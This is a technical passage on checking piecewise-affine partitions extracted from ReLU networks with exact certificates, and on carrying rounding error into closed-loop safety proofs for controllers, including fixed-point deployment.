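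For example, the inequalities x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ b describe the pattern (+,+,−) for three neurons with pre-activations x, y and x + y − b. Written as −x ≤ 0, −y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ b, they add up to 0 ≤ b with multipliers (1,1,1).

| b | Sum with multipliers (1,1,1) | What the evidence proves |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 ≤ −1 | the set is empty |
| 0 | 0 ≤ 0 | the set has no interior, but it may contain points, and it does contain (0,0) |
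| 10⁻⁹ | 0 ≤ 10⁻⁹ | nothing, but the point (2⁻³², 2⁻³²) satisfies all three inequalities strictly, so the region exists |

A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ cannot reliably distinguish the last two cases, but the checker can with a few additions. The checker also resolves the earlier slab example. The point x₁ = 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ proves that the slab exists. Multipliers (1,1) give 0 ≤ −2⁻²³ for the contradictory pattern x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 2⁻²³.

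Simplex solvers already compute the multipliers as the dual solution of the largest-margin program, so no extra search is needed. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that an empty set in d dimensions always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many inequalities describe it. With four inputs, five non-zero multipliers are enough for each pruned branch. The paper's calculus also clears denominators, so each certificate is a short list of integers.

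Gokavarapu's examples show why the strict version is useful. To refute a safety violation m(x) < 0, where m is a safety margin, he replaces it with m(x) ≤ −1/12 and gives a Farkas certificate for the new system. That certificate does not rule out violations smaller than 1/12. A separate certificate proves m(x) ≥ 0 in this example, but keeping the strict inequality would have avoided the gap.

### Repairing approximate multipliers

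A solver returns rounded multipliers. Some may be slightly negative, and Σ λ_i a_i is usually a small vector r instead of zero. The checker sets the negative multipliers to zero and computes r exactly. Adding up the inequalities then gives

r·x ≤ Σ λ_i b_i,

which is not yet a contradiction. If the input box is l ≤ x ≤ u, the checker can cancel each leftover coefficient with one side of the box. When r_j is positive, it adds r_j times the inequality −x_j ≤ −l_j, and when r_j is negative, it adds |r_j| times x_j ≤ u_j. The left side is now exactly zero, and the certificate is valid if the right side is still negative.

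Suppose b = −1 in the example, x and y lie between −2 and 2, and the solver returns the multipliers 0.3333, 0.3333 and 0.3334. The weighted sum of the inequalities is then 0.0001x + 0.0001y ≤ −0.3334. Adding 0.0001 times each of the bounds −x ≤ 2 and −y ≤ 2 gives 0 ≤ −0.3330, which is false, so the checker accepts. Double-precision multipliers usually leave coefficients of about 10⁻¹⁶ on x and y, and adding multiples of the bounds then works even for b = −10⁻⁹.

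The repair fails for b = 0 because it turns 0 ≤ 0 into 0 ≤ 0.0004. The checker can instead take from the solver only which multipliers are non-zero, and recompute their values. It solves Σ λ_i a_i = 0 and Σ λ_i = 1 in fractions, a system of at most d + 1 equations, and confirms that no multiplier is negative. In the example this gives exactly (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the solver returned the wrong rows, the case goes to an exact solver.

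### A safe bound without fractions

In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published a version of this repair that runs entirely in floating point. It gives a guaranteed upper limit on the maximum of c·x subject to a_i·x ≤ b_i and l ≤ x ≤ u. For any non-negative multipliers, let r = c − Σ λ_i a_i. Every permitted x then satisfies

c·x = Σ λ_i (a_i·x) + r·x ≤ Σ λ_i b_i + Σ_j max(r_j l_j, r_j u_j).

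The program computes the right-hand side safely by using directed rounding, a processor setting that always rounds up or always rounds down. It calculates each r_j once in each direction, which gives an interval that contains the true value. It then sums the right-hand side while rounding upwards, using the largest product that each interval allows. The result is a valid bound for any non-negative multipliers, though poor multipliers make it looser. This takes about as much computation as two matrix-vector products.

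This bound prevents the earlier error, in which a solver could stop too soon while maximising x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸ x₁ in the square [−1, 1]², and the program would then delete the facet on x₂ = 0. With multiplier 1 on the constraint, r is (5 × 10⁻⁸, 0) and the safe bound is 5 × 10⁻⁸, the true maximum. Because the bound is above zero, the program keeps the facet.

If a safe upper bound on the maximum of the largest-margin program is below zero, the set is empty. For a flat set the true maximum is zero, and a bound rounded upwards will almost always be slightly above zero, so flat sets still need exact multipliers.

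A certificate also proves nothing about the network if the rows are wrong. In deeper layers, the checker can compute the effective weights in integer arithmetic or use floating-point rows with error bounds. Suppose the true coefficients of a row differ from the computed ones by at most α_j and its constant by at most β. Let X_j be the largest |x_j| in the box. Adding β + Σ α_j X_j to the computed constant loosens the row so that every point in the box that satisfies the true row also satisfies the loosened one. If no point in the box satisfies all the loosened rows, the true region is empty. To show that a region is nonempty, the checker subtracts the same amount from each row's constant and looks for a point in the box that satisfies the tightened rows.

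The earlier neuron with incoming weights 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ involves heavy cancellation. Its computed effective weight in single precision is 0, with an error bound of about 36. The loosened row excludes almost nothing, so the checker does not prune the active branch, and the extraction recomputes the row exactly.

### Filtering out the easy signs

Each of these checks depends only on the sign of a computed number s. If ε bounds the rounding error and |s| > ε, the sign is correct. A filter accepts such signs and recomputes only the rest in exact arithmetic.

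For the neuron x + y − 1 at x = 1 and y = 2⁻²⁵, single precision can return 0 with an error bound of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the filter rejects the result. Double precision returns 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ with a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the filter certifies the neuron as active. At the earlier triple point (1/49, 1/49), double precision gave about −2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the third neuron instead of zero. This is within the error bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the value is recomputed in exact arithmetic, which gives zero.

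Jonathan Shewchuk's 1997 adaptive predicates refine this idea for geometric tests, such as which side of a line a point lies on. They start with a floating-point result and its error bound. If the bound does not exclude zero, they add correction terms in stages, reusing the earlier work. These corrections are possible because, unless the sum overflows, the rounding error of an addition is itself a floating-point number, which five more operations recover. For example, 1 + 2⁻⁶⁰ rounds to 1 in double precision, and the recovered error is 2⁻⁶⁰. A sum of several floating-point numbers can therefore represent the exact result.

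Shewchuk's programs cover a few fixed tests in two and three dimensions, so an extraction program would need its own versions. Integer arithmetic is simpler to program and probably fast enough if few signs reach the exact stage. A filtered extraction could work as follows:

1. Run the extraction in double precision, saving a centre for each region and multipliers for each pruned branch.
2. Check this evidence with directed rounding or error bounds, and accept whatever they settle.
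3. Recompute the remaining rows in integers and the remaining multipliers in fractions, then check again.
4. Give any case that is still open to an exact solver. If it finds a region that the first step had discarded, resume the extraction from there.

### Why a tree is easier to certify than a list

A decision tree's splits cover the whole domain, however poor the extraction was. Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra to prove a similar lemma for ReLU splits, which states that any solution of the network's constraints satisfies those of the active branch or those of the inactive branch. A tree can be wrong only where the program discarded a branch or recorded a wrong formula.

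The checker walks through the tree from the root and records the activation pattern along each path. It has to confirm that:

- each test is the pre-activation of a neuron, with the effective weights for the pattern so far;
- each neuron that a path does not split on has a certificate against the missing branch;
- each leaf has the affine law of its pattern.

The checker can verify a region's affine law by recomposing the layers in integer arithmetic. It can also evaluate the network exactly at d + 1 points of the region that do not all lie in one hyperplane, because two affine functions that agree at such points are equal. If the program has rounded the law's coefficients, the checker can bound the difference between the rounded and exact laws over the box and report that bound as an error in the output.

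The tree for the three-neuron network with pre-activations x, y and x + y − 1 has six splits, seven leaves and one pruned branch. The multipliers (1, 1, 1) certify that the pruned branch is empty, so this certificate and correct laws at all seven leaves prove that the tree is correct.

A leaf that no input reaches makes the tree larger but not wrong, so leaves need interior points only if the extraction also claims an exact region count. If the tree chooses between discrete actions, a branch with no interior can still contain a tie, so the program should prune only branches that are certified as empty.

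A larger tree needs many certificates, but each one is small. If the tree has 100,000 leaves and the network has 100 neurons, there are at most ten million pruned branches. With four inputs, each certificate has up to five multipliers and five row numbers, or about 50 bytes, so the whole proof takes at most about half a gigabyte.

### Checking that a list covers the domain

A list of regions can pass every test described so far and still be incomplete. The facet march that could not cross the slab returned one real region with the correct law and missed more than a quarter of the square. For a list, the checker also has to prove that the regions cover the whole input box.

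One way to certify that the listed regions cover the box is to check that each of their facets either lies on the boundary of the box or is shared with another listed region on its other side. This check is enough because, if part of the box were uncovered, some line segment would run from a point inside a listed region to an uncovered point while avoiding all faces with fewer than d − 1 dimensions. Where the segment leaves the covered part, it must pass through a facet inside the box. But the region on the other side of that facet covers the next stretch of the segment, which is a contradiction.

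Allamigeon and colleagues describe a similar criterion for cones that should fill the whole space. Every facet must belong to exactly two cones, one on each side, and some direction must lie inside exactly one cone. They looked for a weaker criterion because computing the facets required solving many linear systems. An extraction that has removed the redundant inequalities already has the facets, so pairing them takes much less computation.

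Gokavarapu proves that, in the space of all inputs and neuron values, the polyhedra of two activation patterns meet in a common face, where every neuron on which the patterns differ is zero. This makes the pairs easy to find, because two regions share an entire facet if their patterns differ only in neurons that are zero throughout it. This does not hold for a list that merges regions with the same law, because one large facet may then border several smaller ones.

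Facet pairing can miss a deleted facet. In the slab example, one faulty redundancy test extended the left-hand region over the entire square. All four sides of that region lie on the edge of the box, so the pairing succeeds. The checker therefore also needs non-negative multipliers with Σ λ_i a_i = a and Σ λ_i b_i ≤ b for each deleted row a·x ≤ b. Gokavarapu calls this an entailment certificate. No such certificate exists for the row x₁ ≤ 0.5 if the remaining rows allow x₁ up to 1. The pairing must also compare facets exactly, because with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the facets on the two sides of a missing slab would match.

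A second method checks for gaps by adding up the regions' volumes. If the regions lie inside the box, do not overlap, and have volumes that add up exactly to that of the box, they leave no gap, because any gap would contain a small ball, which has positive volume. If a region's vertices are known, a program can divide it into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and compute each simplex's volume as a determinant divided by d!, where d is the dimension. The volumes stay rational, but the amount of computation grows quickly with d.

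The volumes can add up to the correct total even when the list of regions is wrong. In the earlier example where a program listed the third quadrant of [−1, 1]² twice, the areas added up to 5. If the program had also missed the first quadrant, the total would have been the correct 4. Rounding can also hide small gaps. A missing four-dimensional region with sides of 10⁻⁴ has volume 10⁻¹⁶, which may be too small to change the computed total for [−1, 1]⁴, because double-precision numbers just above its volume of 16 are about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart.

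The check that requires the least computation uses Euler's relation. When polyhedra divide a d-dimensional box and meet face to face, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of two-dimensional faces, and so on with alternating signs up to the regions, equals 1. The three-neuron network on the square [−2, 2]² has 13 vertices, 19 edges and 7 regions, and 13 − 19 + 7 = 1. If the program loses one region but keeps its edges and vertices, the sum is 0.

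Euler's relation does not involve the weights, so it holds for any valid subdivision, including that of a different network. The square with the slab has 8 vertices, 10 edges and 3 regions, and 8 − 10 + 3 = 1. Collapsing the slab to a single line leaves 6 vertices, 7 edges and 2 regions, and 6 − 7 + 2 is also 1, so checking the relation cannot reveal the collapse. It also cannot reveal that two neighbouring regions have been merged, because merging them removes one edge and one region.

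| Check | When it proves coverage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Facet pairing | the facets are complete and the comparison is exact | a region that extends too far because of a deleted facet |
| Exact volume | the regions lie in the box and do not overlap | a gap that a duplicate region of equal volume makes up for |
| Euler's relation | never on its own | collapsed slabs, merged regions and errors that cancel |

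### What small residuals show

Berzins checked his edge-subdivision program by computing residuals, which are the values of the neurons that should be zero at each computed vertex. His residuals were about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the width of the box, which is good evidence against a gross programming error. But residuals are computed only at vertices the program found, so they would not change if it missed a region together with all its vertices.

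If two lines cross at an angle of 10⁻³ radians, a computed vertex with residuals of 10⁻⁷ can lie 10⁻⁴ from the true intersection. The residual test also does not check the non-zero signs, which determine the regions around the vertex.

An edge-subdivision program can get stronger evidence from the vertices it has already computed. The average of a region's vertices is normally an interior point, and one exact run of the network at that point can confirm the region's pattern. In a very thin region, rounding may put the average outside, but the checker then rejects that point. The program would still need one of the coverage checks to show that the list of regions is complete.

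### Certificates in network verifiers

Verifiers that look for violations of a safety property face a similar problem, because they can confirm a violation by running the network, but a "safe" verdict is hard to check independently. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates to Marabou, a verifier that splits on ReLUs and solves linear programs. Marabou records its search as a proof tree, in which each inner node is a split and each leaf contains evidence of a contradiction.

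Marabou treats each neuron's input and output as variables with upper and lower bounds, linked by equations from the layers, instead of composing the layers into effective weights. A certificate is a vector of multipliers that combines these equations into one that no values within the bounds can satisfy. In one example, the combination is −2x₁ + 2x₂ − z = 0, where z is a pre-activation. With x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and z ≥ 0, the left side is at most −2, so it cannot be zero. The multipliers can have either sign because they apply to equations, and the variable bounds limit what any leftover coefficients can contribute. A slightly inaccurate vector therefore remains a proof as long as the maximum of the left side stays below zero.

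Modern verifiers also tighten the bounds thousands of times during a search. Storing a proof of every step would take too much memory, so Isac and colleagues keep one vector for each variable's current upper bound and one for its lower bound. With each vector, they can derive the bound directly from the original bounds and the splits. When a tightening uses the ReLU itself and cannot be derived by combining equations, they record it in the proof tree as a separate lemma, with the rule that justifies it.

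They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou found no violation in 113 of 180 queries, and the proofs contained more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about five in 100,000, and accepted every leaf in 97 of the 113 proofs. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed, in less than 20 seconds per leaf, that all 77 rejected leaves were contradictory, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though its proofs for those leaves had failed the check. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the queries.

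These figures support the division of labour, although extraction from a degenerate network would probably need the exact solver more often. The proofs also leave out part of the computation. Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, and Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still supports certificates for only some of the verifier's features. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of a proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

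The original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could in principle accept a false certificate. Desmartin and colleagues replaced it with one that uses exact real arithmetic and is written in the same language as its correctness proofs. They verified in Imandra that a valid certificate at a leaf rules out every solution there, that the splits cover all cases, and that the ReLU bound rules are correct. They leave a correctness proof of the whole checker to future work.

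Desmartin and colleagues compared their exact checker with the C++ checker on 90 proofs about a robot navigation network. Both accepted every proof, but the exact checker took about 106 seconds on average, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker's average of about 0.05 seconds. They attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the program easier to verify, and expect faster data structures to help.

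Each certificate in an extraction should take less computation, because effective weights remove the neuron variables from the inequalities. With four inputs, combining five rows takes 25 integer multiplications. Computing the rows takes more, up to 12,500 multiplications per first-layer pattern for a second layer of 50 neurons that receives 50 outputs from the first, but all certificates below that pattern in the tree can share the result.

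## Carrying rounding error into the closed-loop proof

A certified partition describes the real-valued function f, but the plant responds to the running network. At every input x in the box, the running network's output lies within the output bound E of f(x). How a proof should use E depends on whether the action varies continuously with the network's output and on whether the network or the extracted controller runs in the loop.

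### Why a wrong activation pattern does no extra harm

Suppose the input x lies in a closed region C_i with affine law ℓ_i. If the partition is correct, f(x) = ℓ_i(x), so the running network's output f̂(x) satisfies

|f̂(x) − ℓ_i(x)| = |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ E.

Near a facet, rounding may give a pre-activation the wrong sign, so the running network has the activation pattern of a neighbouring region. The inequality still holds because the derivation of E allows for this difference.

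For example, at x = 1, y = 2⁻²⁵ in the earlier three-neuron network, single precision can wrongly make the third neuron inactive. The running network then follows the triangle's law, x + y, instead of the correct law, 1. At this input the two laws differ by 2⁻²⁵, or half a unit roundoff, which is less than E, at 55 unit roundoffs.

A proof about a continuous output can therefore keep the partition unchanged and replace each action ℓ_i(x) with the interval [ℓ_i(x) − E, ℓ_i(x) + E].

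Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can bound the real-valued output correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network. If the order of additions varies between runs, they treat the deployed output as a set of values. The interval above contains that set because E allows for every order. They also build networks that misbehave only in one computing environment. If the error model covers that environment, E is at least as large as the resulting deviation, so the proof fails instead of giving false assurance.

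### One step of a linear plant

Let the plant's next state be x⁺ = Ax + Bf(x). With the running network, it is Ax + Bℓ_i(x) + Bq, where |q| ≤ E. *Explicit MPC* (Suardi, Longo and colleagues, 2015) also treats rounding error as a disturbance Bq added to the state. Explicit model predictive control (MPC) computes an optimal control law in advance as a list of polyhedra with one affine law each, the same form as an extracted controller.

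For example, the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + f(x) is unstable without control. The controller f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) returns −x when |x| ≤ 1, −1 when x > 1 and 1 when x < −1. In single precision with |x| ≤ 2, E is 33 unit roundoffs, or about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. At x = 1.9, f(x) = −1, so the next state lies between 1.85 − E and 1.85 + E.

In exact arithmetic, the interval [−2, 2] is invariant, but it has no margin because the state 2 maps to itself. An error there can push the state outside the interval, and the plant then multiplies the state's distance from 2 by 1.5 at every step. If every step added an error of E, the state would be about 0.75 past 2 after 30 steps.

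A proof can use a slightly smaller interval [−c, c]. For c ≥ 1, the condition is 1.5c − 1 + E ≤ c, or c ≤ 2 − 2E, so removing 4 × 10⁻⁶ at each end is enough. For c ≤ 1, the condition is 0.5c + E ≤ c, or c ≥ 2E. The proof can therefore guarantee only that the state comes within about 2E of the origin, so any neighbourhood of the equilibrium that it excludes must be at least that large.

For a set in several dimensions with inequalities h·x ≤ k, the check solves one linear program for each region and each inequality. Over the part of C_i inside the set, the maximum of h·(Ax + Bℓ_i(x)) must be at most

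k − |h·B|E.

The error changes only the right-hand side, so it adds no linear programs, though each maximum still needs a safe upper bound. Vincent and Schwager summarise existing methods for computing robust invariant sets of piecewise-affine systems, and Bq can serve as the disturbance in those methods.

The same recursion handles sensor error if it starts from the largest input error instead of zero. *Memory-Efficient Mixed-Precision Implementations for Robust Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Salamati, Salvia and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error of an r-bit converter by its range divided by 2^r − 1. For 12 bits and a range from −1 to 1, the bound is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. Even before the network amplifies it, this is about four times the single-precision E of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the earlier controller with 50 neurons.

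Sometimes no smaller set works, because the control rule tolerates no error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot at distance p from a wall that chooses a velocity v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p, where T is the time until its next choice. In exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall. But at p = 0 the only permitted velocity is 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because repeated errors can still carry the robot to the wall.

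Teuber and colleagues solve this by letting the robot reverse. They call a rule robust if, in every state, it permits at least one action that stays safe under every error within the bound. Their example controller, v = M − 100/(p + 10), commands a velocity of 0 at the wall when M = 10 and −0.5 when M = 9.5. With M = 9.5 and T = 1, they prove the robot safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the velocity.

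### Guard bands for discrete actions

The interval argument fails for discrete actions, which do not vary continuously with the network's output. Suppose the outputs f_1, …, f_k are scores and the controller takes the action with the largest score. If the running network chooses action a, then for every other action b

f_a(x) + E ≥ f̂_a(x) ≥ f̂_b(x) ≥ f_b(x) − E,

so f_a(x) ≥ f_b(x) − 2E. The guard band is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores differ by at most 2E. Outside it, the running network takes the same action as the real-valued function. Inside it, the proof must establish the property for every action whose score is within 2E of the highest, which also covers every way of breaking ties.

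This requires only a small change to the partition. For each region and each action a, the program adds the inequalities ℓ_a(x) − ℓ_b(x) ≥ −2E for all b and checks the property on the resulting polyhedron with action a. The polyhedra of different actions overlap in the guard band.

Suppose a car's score for "brake" is 10 − d, where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres, and its score for "coast" is 0. The running network might coast until d = 10 − 2E, so the proof must show that braking from there is still safe. A guard band is wider when the scores separate more slowly. With E = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, it extends 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ on each side of the tie if the difference between the two scores' gradients has norm 1, but 0.24 if the norm is 0.001.

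The value 2E is often too pessimistic because both scores use the same hidden neurons. If e bounds the errors of those neurons and w_a and w_b are the output weights, the hidden errors change the score difference by at most |w_a − w_b|·e. Only the rounding errors of the two final sums need to be counted separately.

A controller that acts when a single output exceeds a fixed threshold has a guard band of E on each side of the threshold. If a controller rounds its output to multiples of a step s, both neighbouring actions are possible when the unrounded output is within E of their midpoint. A simpler but looser proof treats the action as ℓ_i(x) with an error of up to s/2 + E everywhere.

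### Rounding errors in a deployed decision tree

If the extracted tree replaces the network, E no longer describes the controller in the loop. Rounding at a split can now send an input down the wrong branch. Let ε bound the error in each computed test, including any rounding of its stored coefficients. An input that reaches a leaf satisfies every test on the path to within ε, but it may lie outside the leaf's region.

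The danger comes from tests that the extraction pruned. The certificate for a pruned test shows that a neuron keeps its state throughout the region, but it does not cover an input outside. Suppose a leaf's region is the thin wedge

0.001x ≤ y ≤ 0,

which lies to the left of the origin. A neuron with pre-activation x − 0.001 is inactive throughout the wedge, so the tree does not test it. If both tests on the path err by ε = 10⁻⁶, the input x = 0.002, y = 10⁻⁶ can still reach this leaf. The neuron is active there with value 0.001, and if its output weight is 100, the leaf's law is wrong by 0.1.

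In 1952, Alan Hoffman proved that the distance from a point to a non-empty polyhedron is at most a constant κ times the largest violation of the polyhedron's inequalities. To see where κ comes from, let y be the point of the polyhedron closest to x. Then x − y = Σ μ_i a_i, where μ_i ≥ 0 and the sum runs over rows a_i that hold with equality at y. Therefore

‖x − y‖² = Σ μ_i a_i·(x − y) = Σ μ_i (a_i·x − b_i) ≤ ε Σ μ_i,

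and dividing by ‖x − y‖ gives a distance of at most ε Σ μ_i / ‖Σ μ_i a_i‖. The constant κ is the largest value of this ratio over linearly independent sets of rows.

A single row of length 1 gives κ = 1, and two perpendicular rows give κ = √2. In the wedge, the rows (0, 1) and (0.001, −1) almost cancel, so κ = 2/0.001 = 2,000. A slope of 10⁻⁶ would give κ = two million. The leaf's law can differ from f(x) by at most (‖g‖ + L)κε, where g is the law's gradient and L is the largest gradient norm of the network in the box. Evaluating the law adds further rounding error.

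An extraction program can avoid most of this amplification by keeping some of the tests it would otherwise prune. In the example, multiplying both rows by 1,000 and adding them proves x ≤ 0, so errors of ε in the two rows weaken the bound to x ≤ 2,000ε = 0.002. The pruned test needs x ≤ 0.001, so the program should restore that test. In general, the program can compare ε times the sum of the multipliers with the margin in the certificate. If a path tests every neuron, each wrong branch changes that neuron's output by at most ε, and the total error follows the recursion e_next = |W|e + ε.

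A proof can also analyse the deployed tree directly, without reference to the network. It loosens every test on a leaf's path by ε and checks the leaf's law or action over the enlarged polyhedron, which contains every input that can reach the leaf. The proof must also cover leaves whose exact regions are empty, because rounding can send inputs to them.

*Explicit model predictive control accuracy analysis* (Knyazev, Zhu and Di Cairano, 2015) bounds the error in the simpler case where an input crosses one facet. As with a dropped region, the error from using the wrong law is at most the distance to the facet times the change in gradient. For a facet on the hyperplane h·x = k, that distance is |h·x − k|/‖h‖. The theorem requires the point of the hyperplane nearest the input to lie on the shared facet, so it does not cover an input near the tip of a wedge.

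In their tests, a controller with actions between −1 and 1 used 12-bit numbers with five fraction bits. The largest error at randomly chosen states was about 0.1. When they sampled states close to shared facets, the largest error was 0.15, at a facet with a bound of 0.19, so random simulation had missed the worst cases.

Salamati and colleagues define a tube around each border as the set of points that satisfy its constraints to within a tolerance. But their program checks for the largest error only at the corners of a small box around each vertex, with sides of twice the tolerance. At the tip of the wedge, the tube extends 2,000 times the tolerance, so this check could miss the largest error.

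### Inputs that match no region or several

*Robust explicit MPC design under finite precision arithmetic*, by Suardi, Longo and colleagues, compares searching a list of regions with searching a tree for a pendulum controller whose numbers have four fraction bits. The list search leaves gaps and overlaps between regions. Some leaves of the tree become unreachable, but other leaves cover their area.

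Even if neighbouring regions store the same row for their shared facet, rounding can still cause problems where several boundaries meet. Three lines through one point form six regions, but rounding can give an input a combination of three signs that belongs to none of them. The input then matches no region if each region keeps all three inequalities, or three regions if the program has removed redundant inequalities.

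The lookup in Salamati et al. is a chain of "if" and "else if" tests with no final "else", so an input that falls in a gap between regions gets no new action. A safer lookup accepts a region if every computed violation is at most ε. The region that contains the input always passes, so there are no gaps, and any other region that passes has a true violation of at most 2ε. For a continuous output, the program can use any match, and the Hoffman bound applies with 2ε in place of ε. For discrete actions, the proof has to cover the action of every possible match.

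### Guarantees for controllers in low precision

Suardi and colleagues test whether a controller can tolerate its own rounding errors. They compare each leaf of the exact tree with every overlapping leaf of the rounded tree, and use linear programs to bound the resulting error in the state. They then design a new controller that is robust to an error of this size. The new controller has different regions and a different error bound, so they repeat the process and select a design whose actual bound is below the one it was designed for.

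The controller ran on a programmable chip and had to keep a simulated inverted pendulum's angular velocity below π/8. Each row gives results from about 1,000 runs.

| Controller | Regions | Memory (KB) | Runs that broke the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single precision | 75 | 31.90 | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary, 12 fraction bits | 75 | 22.26 | 85.4% | 0.0002 |
| Ordinary, 8 fraction bits | 75 | 19.04 | 87% | 0.0357 |
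| Robust, 8 fraction bits | 28 | 5.18 | 0% | 0 |
| Robust to too small an error, 8 fraction bits | 27 | 4.98 | 9.7% | 0.0093 |

Four more bits made the ordinary controller's violations much smaller but hardly less frequent. An optimal controller often drives the system up to its limit, where even a small error pushes it over. The robust controller did about 3% worse on the measure it was designed to minimise.

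The design loop is not guaranteed to succeed. Suardi and colleagues had reported that the error bounds converge after a few rounds, but they withdrew this claim in 2015 because in most cases the bounds do not converge. With fewer than 8 fraction bits, they found no robust controller. The computation also grows with the square of the number of regions, so a ReLU network with 100,000 regions would require a way to skip distant pairs. Suardi and colleagues also treat double-precision results as exact, so their guarantee assumes that the original partition is correct.

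Salamati and colleagues divide a fixed error budget between errors from choosing the wrong region and errors from evaluating the control law. For a pendulum controller with 14 regions, the budget was 0.05, of which choosing the wrong region accounted for 0.019. The remaining 0.031 let Daisy, a tool that bounds rounding errors and chooses word lengths, reduce the memory from 13,824 bits at a uniform 32-bit precision to 6,084 bits. The largest controller they analysed had 1,829 regions, and the analysis took just over five hours.

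Teuber and colleagues give the strongest guarantee for neural networks, because their proofs cover unlimited operating time. They prove the real-valued network safe under a chosen error bound, then use Daisy to generate a fixed-point program that stays within that bound. They describe the guarantees of *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* as limited to a finite time.

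The case studies were adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. For a cruise controller with 256 ReLU neurons and a continuous output, the original control rule relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate, so it had to be revised before the proof could tolerate any error. Verification then took 9.3 minutes with an error bound of 1.0, compared with 2.0 minutes without errors. A version with three discrete actions took about a minute either way, with a bound of 0.01. The two collision-avoidance networks needed 42-bit numbers when all numbers had the same length, while 32 bits were enough for the cruise controllers.

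The method still depends on a correct analysis of the real-valued function, even though it does not list regions. It uses the verifier nnenum for this analysis, and nnenum solves its linear programs in floating point, so solver tolerance remains a possible source of error.

### Fixed-point deployment

A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a fixed power of two, 2^−l. Additions are exact unless they overflow, so their order does not matter and the deployed network is a single well-defined function. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to verify deployed networks soundly.

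Suppose the format stores the weights and biases exactly, and the processor adds the products at full precision and truncates once per neuron. Each truncation loses less than 2^−l, so the error recursion becomes e_next = |W|e + 2^−l. For the earlier controller, with 50 hidden neurons and absolute output weights that add up to 10, E is 11 × 2^−l. With 16 fraction bits, E is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, close to the single-precision bound. Truncating every product separately raises E to 90 × 2^−l, or about 1.4 × 10⁻³.

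These bounds require a separate check for overflow, which can turn a large positive sum into a negative one. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) also analyses overflow and arithmetic error separately, for controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step.

In principle, a verifier could avoid needing E by modeling the integer arithmetic exactly. But Teuber and colleagues note that this problem is PSPACE-hard, and that the tools for it cannot handle the polynomial constraints in their closed-loop proofs. For linear plants, Abate, Bessa and colleagues instead account for finite-precision arithmetic while searching for the controller, in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*.

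A deployed decision tree benefits more, because integer arithmetic can evaluate its tests exactly. With 12-bit sensor readings and the 36-bit coefficients of a three-layer network with 8-bit weights, each product has at most 48 bits. The sum of four products and a constant of similar size fits easily into a 64-bit integer. Every reading then takes the correct branch, and the certificates for pruned tests remain valid. A network with ordinary single-precision weights may need 114-bit coefficients. The sums then need about 130 bits, which a small processor has to compute in several steps. Even with exact tests, the proof must account for the difference between the sensor reading and the true state, and for any rounding in the leaf's affine law.
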